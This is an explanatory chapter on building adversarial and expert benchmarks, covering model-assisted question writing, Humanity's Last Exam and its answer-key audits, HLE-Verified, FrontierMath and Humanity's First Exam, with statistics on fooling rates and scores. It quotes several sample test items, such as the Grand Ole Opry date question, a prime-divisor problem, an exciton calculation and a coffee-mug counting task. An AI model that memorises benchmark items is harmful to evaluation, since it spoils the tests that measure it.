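The trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel* used AI systems to help them answer questions, but models can also help people write questions. A model can draft a question in seconds, and a program can test it on the adversary before the writer sees it. This could save writers many of the failed attempts that make it expensive to write questions against strong models. It could also lead them all to the same few ideas.

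### A model that suggests questions

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, tested what they call a generative annotation assistant. Crowdworkers read a short Wikipedia passage and wrote five questions about it. With the assistant, they worked as follows:

1. The worker highlights an answer in the passage. In some settings, another model suggests the answer too.
2. The assistant suggests a question with that answer.
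3. The worker accepts the question, edits it, asks for another or writes their own.
4. In the adversarial settings, the adversary then answers the question. The worker earns a bonus if it is wrong and checkers confirm the error.

Unlike in "Beat the AI", workers could also submit questions that the adversary got right.

The assistant was BART, a language model that the researchers trained to write a question from a passage and an answer. One version learned from SQuAD, one from AdversarialQA (the questions from "Beat the AI") and one from both. Since BART can write many questions for the same answer, the researchers compared three ways of deciding which to show first:

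- **Likelihood order** starts with the questions BART considers most probable.
- **Adversarial order** starts with those on which the adversary's answer overlaps least with the intended one.
- **Uncertainty order** starts with those on which the adversary is least confident.

When suggestions are in adversarial order, a program does much of the searching for failures. But a suggested question that doesn't fit its answer also moves to the top, because the adversary's answer won't match the suggested one. The worker then has to repair the question or ask for another.

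The researchers randomly assigned workers to twenty settings and collected 2,000 checked questions in each. The adversary was the best question-answering model on Dynabench at the time, an ELECTRA model trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and machine-written questions.

### Speed and yield

The table shows twelve of the twenty settings.

| Collection | Assistant's training data | Order of suggestions | Median seconds per question | Validated fooling rate | Minutes per validated success |
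|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No assistant | – | 57.2 | 0.63% | 192 |
| Ordinary | SQuAD | Likelihood | 37.5 | 0.62% | 145 |
| Ordinary | SQuAD | Adversarial | 55.6 | 4.02% | 29 |
| Adversarial | No assistant | – | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 |
| Adversarial | SQuAD | Likelihood | 61.1 | 2.25% | 58 |
| Adversarial | SQuAD | Adversarial | 62.6 | 4.66% | 29 |
| Adversarial | AdversarialQA | Likelihood | 54.2 | 3.09% | 41 |
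| Adversarial | AdversarialQA | Adversarial | 63.9 | 6.30% | 21 |
| Adversarial | Both | Likelihood | 53.6 | 2.64% | 45 |
| Adversarial, answers suggested | AdversarialQA | Likelihood | 38.5 | 5.63% | 16 |
| Adversarial, answers suggested | AdversarialQA | Adversarial | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 |
| Adversarial, answers suggested | Both | Adversarial | 56.3 | 9.53% | 13 |

In ordinary collection, ordering suggestions by likelihood cut the time per question by about a third and left the fooling rate unchanged. Adversarial order saved almost no time but raised the fooling rate to 4.02%, more than twice the rate for unassisted workers who were trying to fool the model. The workers in ordinary collection never interacted with that model, although the researchers had used it to choose the suggestions they saw.

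In adversarial collection, the assistant trained on SQuAD hardly affected speed. Bartolo and colleagues say it made workers slightly slower, which was true for two of the three suggestion orders, by about a second. It still raised the fooling rate. The assistant trained on AdversarialQA raised it further, but workers took longer to handle its harder suggestions, up to 72.1 seconds per question when suggestions were ordered by uncertainty. Suggesting answers as well helped most, cutting the time by up to 37% and raising the fooling rate to about five times the rate without assistance. The adversary still answered about nine in ten questions correctly.

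Workers asked the assistant for an average of 0.73 suggestions per question when they chose the answers themselves and 0.91 when a model suggested the answers. They must therefore have written at least 27% of the questions in the first case, and at least 9% in the second, without asking for a suggestion.

### Did the questions make better training data?

The researchers trained a new ELECTRA model on the 2,000 questions from each setting. The table gives F1 scores for some of these models. MRQA is a collection of twelve question-answering datasets, including SQuAD.

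| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no assistant | 85.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, SQuAD assistant, adversarial order | 84.7 | 45.5 | 26.1 | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 85.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, SQuAD assistant, uncertainty order | 86.1 | 51.8 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 58.4 |
| Adversarial, AdversarialQA assistant, answers suggested, likelihood order | 83.8 | 49.7 | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
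| Adversarial, AdversarialQA assistant, answers suggested, adversarial order | 83.9 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The best assisted setting beat unassisted adversarial writing by 6.1 points on the BERT set and 3.8 on the RoBERTa set, but no assisted setting beat it on the BiDAF set or MRQA. When the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to every training set, the best assisted settings were slightly ahead on both the BiDAF set (55.4 to 53.2) and MRQA (61.0 to 60.1). Each comparison is between the best of fifteen assisted adversarial settings and a single baseline, so leads this small could be luck.

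A higher fooling rate did not reliably mean better training data. In ordinary collection, adversarial order produced more than twice as many successes as unassisted adversarial writing, but the model trained on the resulting data scored lower on all five tests. The randomised trial by Kaushik and colleagues also supports this.

### What practice can do without an assistant

In 2022 a workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection held a contest in which people wrote questions without writing assistants. According to the rules in the DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), each team submitted 100 questions meant to fool the best question-answering model then on Dynabench. Teams could practise freely on the model from separate accounts, but could not withdraw an official question. An expert then checked the submissions.

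Romero Diaz and colleagues, one of the teams, counted 45 of their 100 questions as fooling the model and 43 as failing to. The other 12 were the scoring errors described earlier. Ten of those were real successes that the platform had missed, which brought the true total to 55. Members writing alone improved with practice, from no successes at first to success rates of 44%, 50% and finally 61%.

The winning team reported a rate of 62% before the expert check. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, explain that the team listed linguistic and reasoning problems that the model might get wrong, tried them out, and used the most successful ones in the contest. They recommend this systematic approach. They also had the impression that larger groups did better, because each person had different ideas about what the model would do.

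According to one passage in the contest, the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked which venue hosted it on June 13, 1935. The model matched the day and month and answered "Dixie Tabernacle". Kovatchev and colleagues acknowledge that people are less likely to ask such questions in ordinary use, but argue that a good system should still handle them.

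Both teams had far higher success rates than the best-assisted crowdworkers, who reached 9.53%. The comparison is rough because the contestants were specialists who had practised and who spent much longer on each question. Crowdworkers with an assistant could take less time per success, needing as little as 11 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for crowdworkers without one and about 26 for Romero Diaz and colleagues working alone. An assistant can therefore make up for much of the difference in skill, at least when the aim is to get many successes.

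### Models draft and people check

In more recent projects, a language model often writes the first draft and people check it. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) had models combine two randomly chosen skills in one question, such as geometry and prime numbers. People changed 130 of the 210 questions they kept. One draft asked for the sum of the smallest and largest prime divisors of 15⁴ + 16⁴, which a model can find by calculating the number and factoring it. The reviser asked instead for the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. That number is too long to work out by hand, but it must be divisible by 23 + 17, or 40, and therefore by 2 and 5. It isn't divisible by 3, so the answer is 2 + 5 = 7.

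*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) started from Korean exam questions that at least two of three Korean models had answered incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed the knowledge each question required, then wrote new multiple-choice questions that needed the same knowledge but made it harder to apply. For example, a new question might describe a case where two rules seem to apply, so the reader has to decide which one governs it.

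GPT-5.5 also judged each draft by eleven criteria, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano tried to answer it. A draft passed if it met every criterion and GPT-5-nano got it wrong. GPT-5.5 could revise each failed draft once. Of 1,964 drafts, 623 passed, 294 of them without revision. People then checked 301 and accepted 252 straight away. Another 35 passed after GPT-5.5 revised them using the checkers' comments, for a total of 287.

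The 84% acceptance rate is high for questions selected because a model failed on them. One reason may be that GPT-5-nano is weak enough to fail on many sound questions. Before revision, it failed on 47% of the drafts that met all the criteria and on only 35% of the others. If faulty answer keys had caused most of its failures, it should have failed more often on the drafts that didn't meet the criteria. But a question too hard for GPT-5-nano may be easy for a leading model.

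Human checking was still the bottleneck. Kim and colleagues ran short of time and money, so they left 41 combinations of source question and difficulty level unchecked, although each had a draft that passed the automatic stage. In the second of two batches, only one person judged each question. Automatic checks are not a safe replacement for human ones. In an early trial for *ORQA* (2026), a set of questions about occupations, automatic and human judgements of whether a draft was good agreed only about 67% of the time.

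### Do assisted questions become too easy or too similar?

The main objection to writing assistants is that they may suggest only the kinds of difficulty they have already learned. The results from Bartolo and colleagues partly support this. In adversarial collection, every setting with an assistant trained only on AdversarialQA beat unassisted writing on the BERT and RoBERTa sets, which are also part of AdversarialQA. Every setting with the SQuAD assistant did worse on both. The assistants seem to have passed on the style of their training questions.

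Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared questions drafted by GPT-4 Turbo with questions written by people. They used the model to make new versions of DROP, which tests numerical reasoning, and CondaQA, which tests understanding of what negated statements imply. One of the researchers judged 88.7% of the generated DROP questions and 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, and specialists often preferred the generated questions because they followed the guidelines more closely. But the generated questions were easier for models. On DROP, all five models tested scored between 17 and 24 F1 points higher on the generated questions than on the human ones. On CondaQA, GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the five on the human questions and the highest on the generated ones.

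Part of the difference on DROP arises because the people who wrote the original questions had to write ones that BiDAF got wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. Gill and colleagues also removed generated questions on which people's answers disagreed. Their result is a good argument against using unscreened drafts as a test, but it doesn't settle what happens when an adversary screens the drafts and people revise them.

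In the mathematics project, models sometimes wrote interesting, correct questions that they then failed to solve. But they make more errors when they write questions near the limit of their ability. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) reports that a model asked to target weak areas is prone to writing flawed problems. In *DéjàQ* (2026), models repeatedly altered existing mathematics problems, and genuinely new and correct problems became harder to find as the model making the changes improved.

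The evidence on similarity is more limited. Bartolo and colleagues treat the fooling rate as an indicator of diversity, but a writer can raise it by repeating one successful trick. *InfoSynth* (2026) measures diversity more directly, for programming problems. Making model-written variants harder lowered most models' scores by 8% to 15%, but the problems became less diverse and less novel because they clustered around a few difficult topics. Pairing skills at random is one remedy. The 210 mathematics questions covered 109 of the 114 skills on the researchers' list, which shows a good spread of topics, though not necessarily of ways to make a question hard.

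A writing assistant can make each question more original while making the whole set more alike. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026), 20 graduate students revised problems they had written, using either two alternative versions or two guiding questions from GPT-4o. The alternative versions raised the average quality score by 1.95 points out of 8, compared with 0.72 for the guiding questions, and also raised novelty more. But the raters judged each problem separately, so if GPT-4o suggested the same new idea to ten students, all ten problems could score well for novelty. The study also had no group that revised without help.

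Researchers could settle the matter by taking equal numbers of sound questions from assisted and unassisted writers and comparing how many kinds of reasoning each set requires. The 40,000 questions that Bartolo and colleagues collected would be a good place to start because the team randomly assigned workers to the settings.

People can also supply the ideas and use models only for screening and checking, though this can be slow. For *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, authors revised their questions or marking checklists until a model's answers met a small enough share of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, banned contributors from using AI to write questions but had models attempt every submission. Two human reviewers compared the models' solutions with the contributors', asked for clarification when the solutions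 disagreed, and corrected 87 items this way.

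## Expert authors against frontier models: Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

In 2021, when crowdworkers wrote questions without an assistant, less than 2% of their attempts produced a sound question that the best model on Dynabench answered incorrectly. By the end of 2024, leading models answered more than 90% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, correctly. Models still miss some easy questions, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show in *Humanity's First Exam*, but researchers who wanted to test advanced knowledge asked specialists to write the questions.

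The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, asked academics in all fields for questions that leading models couldn't answer. They released the result, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), in January 2025. The research group Epoch AI had already begun a similar project, FrontierMath, for mathematics alone. Specialists could still beat the models, but few other people could tell whether the specialists' answers were right.

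### How a question got into the exam

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers and the HLE Contributors Consortium report that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote questions for HLE. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of the Palmyrene text on a Roman tombstone. About three quarters of the questions need a short, exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice, with at least five options.

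A question went through these steps:

1. The author submits the question, the answer key and a worked solution.
2. The website puts the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question has no image, o1-mini and o1-preview try it too.
3. A short-answer question passes if every model gets it wrong. A multiple-choice question can pass even if one model gets it right, since that model may have guessed.
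4. Between one and three reviewers with a graduate degree in the field grade the question and suggest improvements.
5. The organisers and trained reviewers choose the questions for the final set.

The organisers also describe the multiple-choice rule as requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. With six models and five options, the two descriptions agree, because one right answer in six is 17% and guessing gives 20%. With the four models that tried image questions, they conflict, because one right answer in four is 25%.

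| Stage | Questions | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More than 70,000 | – |
| Beat the models | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | About 6,000 | 46% |
| Final public set | 2,500 | 42% |

That is about 28 attempts per public question. The number per accepted question was somewhat lower, because the organisers also kept some accepted questions in a private set to detect models that had trained on the public one.

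The prize fund was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The organisers awarded prizes for quality, so an author earned nothing just for making a model fail. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The prizes alone come to $200 per public question, before the cost of reviewing questions and running models, compared with about $1 for an ANLI example.

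Reviewers checked thoroughly that each question was precise, original and hard to look up, but they were less thorough about whether the answer was correct. According to the preprint that announced the test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if this would take more than five minutes.

The organisers relied on the public to find many of the remaining mistakes. According to Scale AI, the first release had 3,000 questions. A month later, the company offered rewards for reports of major errors, and the organisers checked each report, consulting the question's author where necessary. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. The final public set had 2,500 questions.

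### What a rejection told the author

When a short-answer question failed the screen, its author learned that at least one model had matched the answer key. The organisers encouraged authors to change a question when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, so authors must have been able to read some of the models' explanations. They had no retrieval panel or highlighted words like those in the Maryland interface. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, the strongest model in the screen, and showed users only a summary.

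A question could also be rejected through bad luck. If six models know nothing about a multiple-choice question and guess independently among five options, there is about a 34% chance that at least two will be right. The question will then be rejected even though it was too hard for all six. The organisers suggested adding options to make lucky guesses rarer, but the author has to be sure that each added option is wrong.

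A question could also pass the screen by luck, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If six models each solve a short-answer question one time in five, and their errors are independent, all six will fail 26% of the time. This helps explain why the screening models scored above zero on the finished test. The organisers kept such questions instead of screening them again, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

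The screening rule passed a question whether the models gave different wrong answers or all gave the same one, but this pattern could have been more useful to authors than the pass or fail result. If six models give six different wrong answers, they probably lack the knowledge or are guessing. If all six agree on an answer that differs from the key, they may share a misconception, but the key may also be wrong, so the author has reason to recheck it.

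### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. Progress was fast but a little slower than that, judging by *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the leading models of early 2026 on the questions without images.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full public set | 2.7% |
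| o1 | Full public set | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full public set | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | Full public set | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Text only | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text only | 40.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | HLE-Diamond | 72.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | HLE-Diamond | 80.2% |

In September 2026, the organisers launched HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. The last two scores therefore reflect cleaner questions as well as better models. By October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis included HLE-Diamond in its main index and listed the original HLE as a legacy evaluation (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). HLE-Diamond still separates models well, since Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scores 44.9% on it.

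The early scores were low partly because authors had selected questions that four to six particular models got wrong. But the questions were also hard for DeepSeek-R1, which was not one of those models. It scored 8.5% on the text questions, only slightly more than o1 scored on the full set. Models released after January 2025 had a different advantage, because their developers could see the public questions.

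The organisers also compared each model's stated confidence in its answers with how often it was right. A model that claims 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89 percentage points and GPT-5 an error of 50. The organisers concluded that models often give wrong answers with high confidence. That is probably true of many questions, but when the answer key is wrong, a model that is confident and right also looks overconfident.

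### The organisers' estimate and the FutureHouse audit

Before the release, the organisers hired students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student's answer differed from the key, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused problems, such as those that depended on rounded numbers, and had students solve another 200. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. For a random sample of 200, the margin of error would be about plus or minus five percentage points.

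FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published a less favourable estimate in July 2025. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that FutureHouse examined the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the answer keys and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

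The organisers replied in the 2026 paper. Experts they had commissioned to review biology, chemistry and health questions disagreed with about 18% of the answer keys. If one dissenting expert had been enough to reject a key, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. The organisers argue that a question needs several reviewers and a reply from its author, because in several cases one reviewer knew of decisive evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

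This is a good reason not to trust a single reviewer. It explains much of the difference between 18% and 30%, but it doesn't show that the lower figure is right. Authors helped settle the disputes, and they had prizes, co-authorship and their reputations at stake. They also knew more about their questions than anyone else in the discussion, which made them persuasive whether or not they were right.

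Two other parts of the reply are less convincing. The organisers say that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which reviewers can't verify in published work. A contributor may well be right and the literature wrong, but then the answer key depends on one person's word. The organisers also say that outside reviewers misunderstood some multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is only the most plausible option. But they had required every question to have an unambiguous answer, and specialists can disagree about which option is most plausible.

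### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer key and the worked solution separately. Several leading models then tried each question eight times, and the researchers compared the results with the key. Staff experts made the final decision and accepted 668 questions, or 27%, unchanged.

Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable. Each repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test. Staff experts chose or combined the proposals, producing 1,143 revised questions. The researchers labelled the remaining 689 uncertain and recorded what kind of specialist might settle each one.

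Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so they don't show that 46% of the answer keys were wrong. The published scores allow a better estimate of how many questions had a fault that affected scores. The table gives accuracy on text questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only the text questions where the researchers changed the question or the answer key.

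| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed, before | Changed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

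Nearly all of the overall gain must come from the changed questions, so their share of the test is the overall gain divided by the gain on those questions. For GPT-5.2 this is 9.95 divided by 38.04, or 26%, and most other models give almost the same result. Zhai and colleagues therefore changed the wording or answer key of about a quarter of the text questions. Some changes only repaired notation, so the share of questions with wrong answer keys is lower.

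One clear mistake concerned an exciton, an electron bound to the positively charged gap it has left behind. In a two-dimensional material, its binding energy at level *n* is *R*/(*n* − ½)², where *R* is a constant called the Rydberg energy. If the binding energy is 2 electronvolts at the first level, *R* is 0.5 and the binding energy at the third level is 0.08. The original solution confused several energies and arrived at a negative *R*, which makes no physical sense.

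Another of their examples is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was what fraction of proposals the target accepts when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips can calculate the two sets of probabilities slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer testing a real system could still defend the original answer, so the problem may have been an ambiguous question rather than a wrong answer.

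The revision may also be biased. Models helped identify suspicious answer keys and suggested some of the repairs. If the experts deferred to them too readily, the models' scores would rise whether or not the new keys were better. However, no model scored much above 52% on the changed questions, so the experts can't simply have adopted the models' answers. Alibaba also makes Qwen, one of the models it tested, but Qwen gained no more than its competitors.

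The models' ranking hardly changed, though some gaps narrowed. This fits Hardt's argument that noisy labels can distort rankings less than scores. The models also looked better calibrated after the revision. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, so much of its apparent overconfidence there had come from faulty questions.

The organisers don't seem to have published a reply to HLE-Verified. They had already announced HLE-Rolling, which they would keep updating with corrections and new questions. HLE-Diamond followed seven months after the Alibaba revision.

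### Why wrong keys collect and few people can remove them

As in the ANLI example, questions with wrong answer keys make up a growing share of the successes as models improve. In HLE, a small error rate among authors can produce a much higher error rate among the questions that beat the models. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that no model matched any of those keys. Those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that beat the models.

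Each model added to the screen removes some sound questions but very few with wrong answer keys. Using several models therefore raises the error rate even further among the questions that reviewers receive.

Almost any careful reader could review ANLI examples. Reviewing the hummingbird question requires knowing the anatomy of a particular group of birds, and another biologist may be hardly more able to check it than a chemist. Even a specialist may need hours to redo a calculation or find the right paper. Adding reviewers from neighbouring fields helps only if at least one of them can recognise the mistake and convince the others.

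Answers were harder to check in some subjects than in others. Among the questions that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, experts could usually decide whether the answer was valid in mathematics and biology. They judged about 37% of the mathematics answer keys and 38% of the biology and medicine keys invalid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left between about two thirds and three quarters of the keys undecided. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought independent experts could reproduce a result.

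A low rate of proven errors in the humanities therefore doesn't mean that the answers are reliable. A question with an uncertain label may still be good, and the right specialist might confirm its answer quickly. Until someone does, a model's failure on that question is weak evidence of anything.

### Revising keys through repeated audits

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) propose treating answer keys as provisional. They studied the long reports that AI research agents write from many sources. People had to decide whether the scientific literature supported each claim in a report, contradicted it or left it unsettled.

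Huang and colleagues first measured how well experts did this alone. They recruited PhD-level researchers, each with at least one first-author paper in the relevant area, and let them choose the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Huang and colleagues made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. The experts knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they were right on only 60.8% of them.

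That is a poor result. Four out of five hidden claims were false or unsupported, so someone who rejected every claim would have been right 80% of the time if contradicted and unsettled claims counted alike. The experts seem to have accepted many plausible sentences that they should have questioned. A majority vote would not have helped much, because if three independent judges are each right 60.8% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right about 66% of the time.

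Their alternative, called Audit-then-Score, works as follows:

1. A model judges every claim in the current version of the benchmark.
2. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An expert compares this evidence with the recorded reasons for the existing key, and accepts whichever case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version, and only then does the model receive a score.

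The experts audited the work of increasingly capable models over four rounds, and their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Comparing two arguments is evidently much easier than searching the literature from scratch, though some of the gain may also come from looking at the same claim again.

The method suits adversarial datasets because a wrong answer key usually creates the disagreement that triggers an audit. It also directs scarce experts to the questions most likely to be faulty. HLE's rewards for error reports worked in a similar way, but they depended on volunteers noticing a problem and choosing to report it.

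Repeated auditing still misses a wrong answer key when the model's answer matches it, since nobody then submits a challenge. It also makes scores drift upwards, because challenges arise only where the model was marked wrong and so can only raise its score. Challenges based on several unrelated models' answers would reduce this bias, as would audits of randomly chosen keys that no model's answer contradicts.

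Experts may also be persuaded by a well-written argument for a wrong answer. The hidden claims offer some protection because they show whether the experts are still catching errors. But Huang and colleagues knew the answers only because they had inserted the errors themselves. A mistake that the author of an original HLE question believed and defended may be harder to spot. Huang and colleagues also got promising results using a model in the expert's role, but this would bring back the problem of finding a judge stronger than the models it judges.

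### FrontierMath and the Berkeley meeting

Mathematics avoids some of these difficulties because experts can usually agree on whether a solution is correct. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of new problems written by professional mathematicians. Each has a definite answer, such as a large whole number, that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. Epoch AI kept most of the problems private. The leading models solved less than 2% of the original set. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate problems to ones that can take a specialist days, and the 50 problems in Tier 4 are harder.

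Epoch AI held a two-day meeting in Berkeley in May 2025 to collect more problems of the hardest kind. Thirty mathematicians worked in groups and tried their ideas on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. An author could earn $7,500 for each problem the model failed to solve. According to *Scientific American*, the meeting produced ten such problems. That is one for every six days of a mathematician's time. The linguists who wrote against a Dynabench model in 2022 took 26 minutes per success.

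The magazine presented the meeting as a secret gathering at which mathematicians struggled to outsmart AI. One of them, Ken Ono, said he gave the model a question that experts would recognise as an open problem in number theory, and it reached a correct solution in about ten minutes. "Open" is misleading here, because if Ono could tell so soon that the answer was correct, he must have already known it or had a quick way to check it.

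The low yield is also weaker evidence about research ability than the story suggests. The mathematicians needed problems with a single answer that a program could check, which rules out most of what mathematicians do. A model can sometimes find such an answer by spotting a pattern in small cases, without being able to prove it holds. Two days is also a short time to invent and solve a research problem. The meeting does show that some very capable people found it slow and hard to write problems that a small, fast model couldn't solve.

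Scores rose quickly on both parts of the benchmark. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 40.3% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 14.6% of Tier 4. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI held some back to check for an unfair advantage.

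### Problems that nobody has solved

In January 2026 Epoch AI added a set of open problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Because the problems are already known to be hard, question writers don't have to design them to stump a model. They also can't record a wrong answer, since they don't know the answer.

Checking relies on some answers being much easier to verify than to find. For example, finding two whole numbers whose product is a given 300-digit number can be very hard, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Similarly, a mathematician may ask for an object with an unusual combination of properties and supply a program that tests for each one. The program can confirm a correct object even if the mathematician could not have found it.

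The UQ project had no such program, and its reviewers never got to more than a third of the questions whose answers had passed the automatic screen. Epoch AI avoids that backlog by choosing problems whose answers a program can check, but this excludes many important questions, including most that call for a proof or an explanation.

A checking program can also be wrong. It may contain a bug, or it may omit a condition that the mathematician took for granted and so accept a trivial object. Similarly, software such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, however long, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant to ask. That is usually much less work than checking the proof, and a specialist can do it without knowing how to solve the problem.

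## Humanity's First Exam: easy questions that models sometimes miss

Kelly and colleagues at Google released Humanity's First Exam (HFE) in November 2026. Almost any adult can answer its questions and check the answer keys, whereas specialists wrote Humanity's Last Exam and few other people can check their answers. One HFE question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A leading model usually, but not always, gets such questions right, so HFE measures how consistently models succeed.

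### From viral mistakes to 136 families

Kelly and colleagues began with popular X and Reddit posts showing elementary mistakes by newly released models. Such posts are a good source of ideas but poor evidence of how often models fail, because people rarely share correct answers. The researchers combined the posts with published lists of failures and elementary reasoning tests to make a pilot set of 500 questions. Many questions tested several skills at once, which made failures hard to explain, so the researchers divided the material into 23 narrower skills, such as counting objects or following an arrow.

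They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each testing one skill. A seed had to meet four conditions:

1. Five models try it four times each, and at least one of the 20 answers is wrong.
2. The task and the mistake are simple to explain.
3. People can solve it with common sense or by looking, without special knowledge.
4. A failure would seem absurd for a model that can do so much else.

The writers also made four variants of each seed, keeping the task but changing details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Each variant had to draw at least one wrong answer from a panel of seven models.

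| Stage | Families left |
|---|---|
| Seeds that met the conditions | 321 |
| Seeds with four variants that models had missed | 315 |
| Seeds that at least three of four people solved | 251 |
| Families that passed an audit | 136 |

Finally, the researchers dropped one variant from each family. That left 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

The audit removed 46% of the families that reached it because the seed or at least two variants had a fault, such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a change to the task. This share is surprisingly high, since most people had just solved the seeds, and a reviewer had traced only four of 248 wrong human answers to a fault in the question. But people had tried only the seeds, so they could not have noticed faults in the variants. Faulty questions are also more likely than sound ones to pass a test that requires models to fail, as in ANLI.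 Easy questions have the advantage of being quick to check, as people typically needed about a minute and a half per seed.

### One right answer or sixteen

Kelly and colleagues put each question to a model six times and used the answers to estimate three probabilities:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single try is right.
- **pass@4** is the chance that at least one of four tries is right.
- **pass^4** is the chance that all four tries are right.

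The model gets four tries at each of the four questions in a family. Family pass@4 requires at least one of the 16 answers to be correct, and family pass^4 requires all 16.

Suppose a model tries each of the four questions in a family six times and gets only one answer wrong, on the fourth question. Of the 15 ways to pick four of the six tries at that question, five leave out the wrong answer, so its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The other three questions score 100%, so the family's pass^4 is also 33%, although 23 of the model's 24 answers were right.

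Family pass@4 is much more lenient. It would be 100% in this example, and would stay at 100% even if the model always got the fourth question wrong.

### How the models did

The table shows the five models with the highest family pass^4, followed by Anthropic's best model and the weakest of the 18 in the main comparison.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
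| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
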